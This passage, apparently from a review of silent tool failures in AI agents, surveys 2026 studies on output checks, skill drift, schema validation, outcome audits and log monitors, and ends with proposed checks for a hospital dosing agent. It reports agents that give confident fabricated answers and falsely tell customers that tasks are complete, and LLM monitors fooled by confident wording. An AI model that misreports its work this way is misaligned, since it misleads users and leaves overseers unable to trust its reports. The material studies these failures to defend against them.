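A plain warning hardly helped, although agents noticed it. After an earlier version of the warning, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, but most still reported the number. Allowing agents to give no answer helped much more, but the share of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% across models. When SilentGuard withheld the value and accepted only counts that had passed the check, no model's share of wrong answers exceeded 4%.

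Three versions of GPT-5.6, a commercial model, gave wrong answers in 70.2% of faulty runs without SilentGuard and in 0.5% with it, so stronger models need the check too.

In contrast to the poor result for warnings, *Outcome Monitors* reports a gain on a different benchmark. Its monitor learns rules from normal tool results and attaches a note when a result breaks one. The note also lists other tools that could do the same job. These notes raised the share of completed tasks from 10.9% to 28.1%, but the gain disappeared when the researchers removed the list. This fits the third row of the table, where naming other tools also made warnings more useful.

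Withholding answers often leaves the user with none, because SilentGuard almost never recovered the right count. If a quarter of all queries were faulty, it would answer 67% of questions and get 3.3% of those answers wrong, compared with 90% answered and 24.6% wrong without protection. The 1.7% also applies only to faults that the invariant can detect. On six fault types that the team wrote after finishing the method, wrong answers fell from 61.1% to 24.5%. An alternative that tried to recompute the count found more correct answers on these new faults, but it also marked 49 wrong counts as verified.

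The catalogue's faults were artificial, so the team also ran agents on nine of the real services, with one filter name wrong in the documentation. Wrong answers fell from 89.8% to 21.3%. Nearly all of this reduction came from a much simpler check, which rejects any request that uses a parameter not on the service's published list. That check alone left 21.0% of answers wrong. Most of the remaining errors involved four services that put filters inside a line of search text, where a parameter list doesn't help.

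A parameter list also cannot catch a valid field with a value in the wrong format. When the documentation for the wildlife database iNaturalist gave dates in the wrong order, every answer was wrong with the parameter check alone. SilentGuard also repeats a search with a different value to see whether the count changes. This reduced wrong answers to 20.0%, mostly by withholding the count.

### Testing the assumptions in stored skills

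An agent's stored skills can also become outdated between uses. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillGuard, which uses text patterns and a language model to extract testable assumptions from a skill, such as a package version, a web address or a field name. SkillGuard then checks only the assumptions that the procedure needs and ignores incidental mentions, such as a version number in a comment.

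This separation prevents false alarms. Checks on every mentioned value raised an alarm in 40% of cases where nothing relevant had changed, while SkillGuard raised none in 599 such cases.

With the best language model, SkillGuard found 76% of the known changes and raised no false alarms. But the researchers had given it the old and new value of each change, so it only had to decide whether the change affected the skill. With four other models, it found between 24% and 62% of the changes.

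The paper's breakdown by type implies that SkillGuard found 32 of 42 changes, with the misses spread unevenly. It caught all eight changes to web addresses and version numbers, but missed three of nine configuration changes and two of five changes to data schemas. These numbers are small, but they suggest that SkillGuard is weakest on changes that don't simply replace one piece of text with another. A skill may therefore be out of date even if SkillGuard raises no alarm. If a service made three relevant changes and misses were independent, SkillGuard would catch all three only 44% of the time.

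A live test of 49 real skills is closer to actual use, because SkillGuard was not given the changes. SkillGuard compared the skills with package registries, web responses and other public evidence, and flagged 14 of them. According to labels fixed in advance, 12 of those flags were correct. It missed 10 of the 22 outdated skills, which made up 29% of the 35 it passed. Fan and colleagues later judged the two apparent false alarms to be real changes.

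An alarm also helps with repair. The language model repaired 78% of the skills in one attempt when it was told which assumption had failed, compared with 10% when it was told only that the skill was stale.

### Versioned schemas and change notices

A schema can turn a silent failure into an error. *SilentProbe* tested requests that broke a rule, excluding those that were harmlessly corrected. When the rule was in the schema, all 111 requests produced an error. When it was only in the written documentation, 44 of 61 failed silently. One search field accepted 18 department names, but its documentation gave only one example, and models chose an invalid name in all 88 attempts. After the researchers added the names they had found to the schema, models chose an invalid name in none of 89 attempts.

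A validator in front of the services produced 110 of the 111 errors, so an agent's operator can add one without waiting for the provider. But the provider has to publish the rules, and only 15.2% of 721,320 parameters in public API documents had any rule that a program could check.

Versioning and change notices for agents remain proposals. The harness would keep an approved copy of each tool definition, compare it with the current one at the start of every session, and set aside saved notes about any tool that had changed. This would catch renamed fields and new lists of allowed values, but it would miss a change of meaning unless the provider recorded it. The comparison takes very little computation, but someone has to review each difference.

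### Queries with known answers

Another proposal for agents is to run a routine query with a known answer, which can catch a change in what an input means. In the priority example, the IT department could store a test task that everyone agrees is urgent. The harness would read the task every morning and stop the agent if its priority value changed from 1 to 4.

Queries of test records need few calls, but staff have to create the records and keep them out of real work and statistics. The queries cover only the fields in those records, and they can miss a change that affects only new entries, because existing test records stay the same. To catch such a change, staff have to enter new test records regularly through the same forms and devices as real data.

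### A second independent source

In *RIVA*, Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues (2026) built an agent-based system that diagnoses faults in cloud computing systems and accepts a conclusion only after two different tools have tested it. When they made one of the monitoring tools return empty text, their system completed 50.0% of the tasks, compared with 27.3% for an ordinary agent.

The improvement seems to have come from the second tool, because the same system did no better than an ordinary agent when it needed only one tool. But the ordinary agent completed only 28.0% of tasks even when every tool worked, so the result is stronger evidence that cross-checks improve diagnosis than that they protect against faulty tools. Empty text is also easier to doubt than a plausible wrong number.

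Checking a second source catches errors that affect only one of the two, so it misses an error in an original record that both sources copy. It requires extra calls and a rule for handling disagreements, although peak token use in this test was lower than the ordinary agent's. It also works only when another source is available. When Abuzakuk and colleagues required three tools, the system completed no tasks because the benchmark did not offer three ways to check the same thing.

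### Old and new formats side by side

For a planned change, a provider could return each record in both formats for a few weeks, and the harness would compare them field by field. In the priority example, it would find that every old 1 had become a 4 and every old 2 a 3, which would both reveal the change and show how to reverse it. This too is a proposal for agents, though Michigan's comparison of two feeds for the same patients used the same principle.

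The check works only while the provider runs the old and new versions at the same time. It also can't detect a change further upstream, which affects both formats equally. If nurses start using a different pain scale, for example, the two copies of each pain score will still match.

### Fluent answers and steady completion rates

An agent's answer can be just as clear and confident when it is based on a wrong value. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), between 6% and 26% of runs with a tool fault ended with a confident fabrication. A second language model that checked the agent against structured tool outputs reduced this share. This kind of monitor can catch values the agent invents, but it can miss a misleading value returned by the tool itself, because the agent's answer matches the tool's output.

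A steady completion rate is also weak evidence, because the agent may report a task as complete whether or not anything happened. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' closing messages with the state of the database in simulated customer-service tasks. In 616 of 1,730 failures (36%), the agent told the customer that the job was done.

Language models that read the transcripts were poor at finding these cases. Their AUROC never exceeded 0.65, even with the full task specification, because they treated confident wording as a sign of success. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. But it relies on how agents phrase their messages, so a new version of the agent could change the classifier's inputs as well.

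Even an independent test of completion can miss damage. In one experiment in *Outcome Monitors*, a corrupted value spread to later steps in about a fifth of the runs where the researchers could trace it. About two-thirds of the runs where it spread still passed the benchmark's test. The amount of work an agent does is not a much better signal. Kraishan found that agents took an average of 1.47 extra steps after a missing-tool error but only 0.56 after a plausible wrong value.

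### Audits of outcomes in the world

An outcome audit checks what happened, such as whether a refund reached the customer's account, instead of relying on the agent's report. It can catch any change that affects results, including one nobody thought to test for.

Advani's data give some support for independent checks. False reports of success made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result independently. The telecom tasks differed in other ways too, so the checking may not explain the whole gap.

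*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 silent failures over about eight weeks in a personal-assistant system that its developer ran every day. The system had 4,286 automated tests, but people noticed roughly 70% of the failures by reading its output. Wu left out any fault that the tests caught before it did harm, so this comparison understates how well the tests worked, but it still shows how much they missed in one system.

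Audits are slow and take staff time, and small samples miss rare errors. If a changed field spoils 1% of tasks, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. With 300 tasks, the chance is about 5%. An auditor who only reads the agent's own database may also misinterpret the data in the same way the agent did.

### Monitors that read logs

Logs also follow recording rules, which can change. If a program counts the word "fail" in a log and the software starts writing "error" instead, the count drops and the system looks healthier.

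Something similar happened in Wu's system. A summary counted checks with the status "fail" but not those that had crashed, which were marked "error", so it showed every rule as holding while many of the checks were not working. Another 67 checks stored their code under a field name that the program did not read. For months the program ran an empty instruction for each of them and recorded a pass.

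The longest failure Wu reports, a backup that did not work for 60 days, lasted partly because the operating system blocked the diagnostic tools. The tools returned nothing, and this was recorded as normal. A monitor therefore needs separate values for "no problem found" and "could not check".

Logging can also corrupt the agent's own inputs. One function in Wu's system wrote error messages to the channel that carried data. A language model treated these messages as news and sent the user a made-up report about a crisis at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

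The best way to test a monitor is to cause the fault it should detect and see whether it raises an alarm. Wu found the 67 empty checks this way. The method works only for faults that someone has thought of. In a review of 15 incidents, no existing check would have fully prevented any of the failures, but checks added afterwards would at least partly prevent 13 of them from recurring.

### Minimum checks for an agent that drafts hospital orders

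Suppose an agent reads patients' records each morning and drafts medication orders for a doctor to sign. One drug is dosed at 1 mg per kilogram of body weight. The weight field changes from kilograms to pounds, so a 70 kg patient's weight is now recorded as 154. The agent drafts a dose of 154 mg. The draft looks consistent, and the doctor may sign it, because some patients do weigh 154 kg.

The change could happen because the record software converts all stored weights, or because new scales send pounds while old entries stay in kilograms. The table gives the likely result of each check. The combination is a proposal based on the evidence above and on how each check works.

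| Check | Software converts all weights | New scales send pounds |
|---|---|---|
| Match change notices to a list of the fields and units the agent reads | Catches it if the notice mentions units | Catches it only if new equipment also triggers a notice |
| Compare tool definitions with an approved copy | Catches it if the definition states the unit | Misses it |
| Range check and count invariant | Miss it | Miss it |
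| Read a test patient with a stored weight of 70 kg | Catches it | Misses it |
| Put a known weight on a ward scale and read the new entry | Catches it | Catches it if the test includes a new scale |
| Compare each new weight with the patient's previous one | Misses it, since both are in pounds | Catches it, because the weight has risen 2.2 times |
| Have a pharmacist check a sample of drafts at the bedside | Catches it, but late | Catches it, but late |

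The minimum set of checks for doses is the notices, the approved definitions, the known weight on a ward scale, the comparison with earlier weights and the bedside sample. The stored test patient is easy enough to add and can run every hour, whereas testing a scale requires a visit to the ward. Laboratory values need the same checks, with a control sample of known concentration in place of the known weight.

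Searches need the parameter check and, where the record system supports it, the count invariant. Allergy searches need a stricter rule, because an agent that searches for "penicillin" after the hospital has moved to broader allergy codes may find nothing and draft a penicillin order. The harness should fetch the patient's whole allergy list, not a filtered one, and treat an empty list as "unknown" unless a clinician has recorded that the patient has no allergies.

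When a check fails on a value that determines a dose, the harness should withhold the value and block the draft, since agents often use a number despite a warning. It should then request the value from a nurse or pharmacist. It should not simply repeat every call, which could duplicate orders in a hospital. In the 15-service study's tests, a harness that sent each call twice still left 74.4% of answers wrong on the catalogue, and on another benchmark it repeated actions such as bookings and payments 2.36 times per run.

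Once a month, staff should change a unit in a test copy of the record system and confirm that the agent stops drafting. They should also block the harness's access to a field and confirm that the harness reports "could not look" and not "normal".
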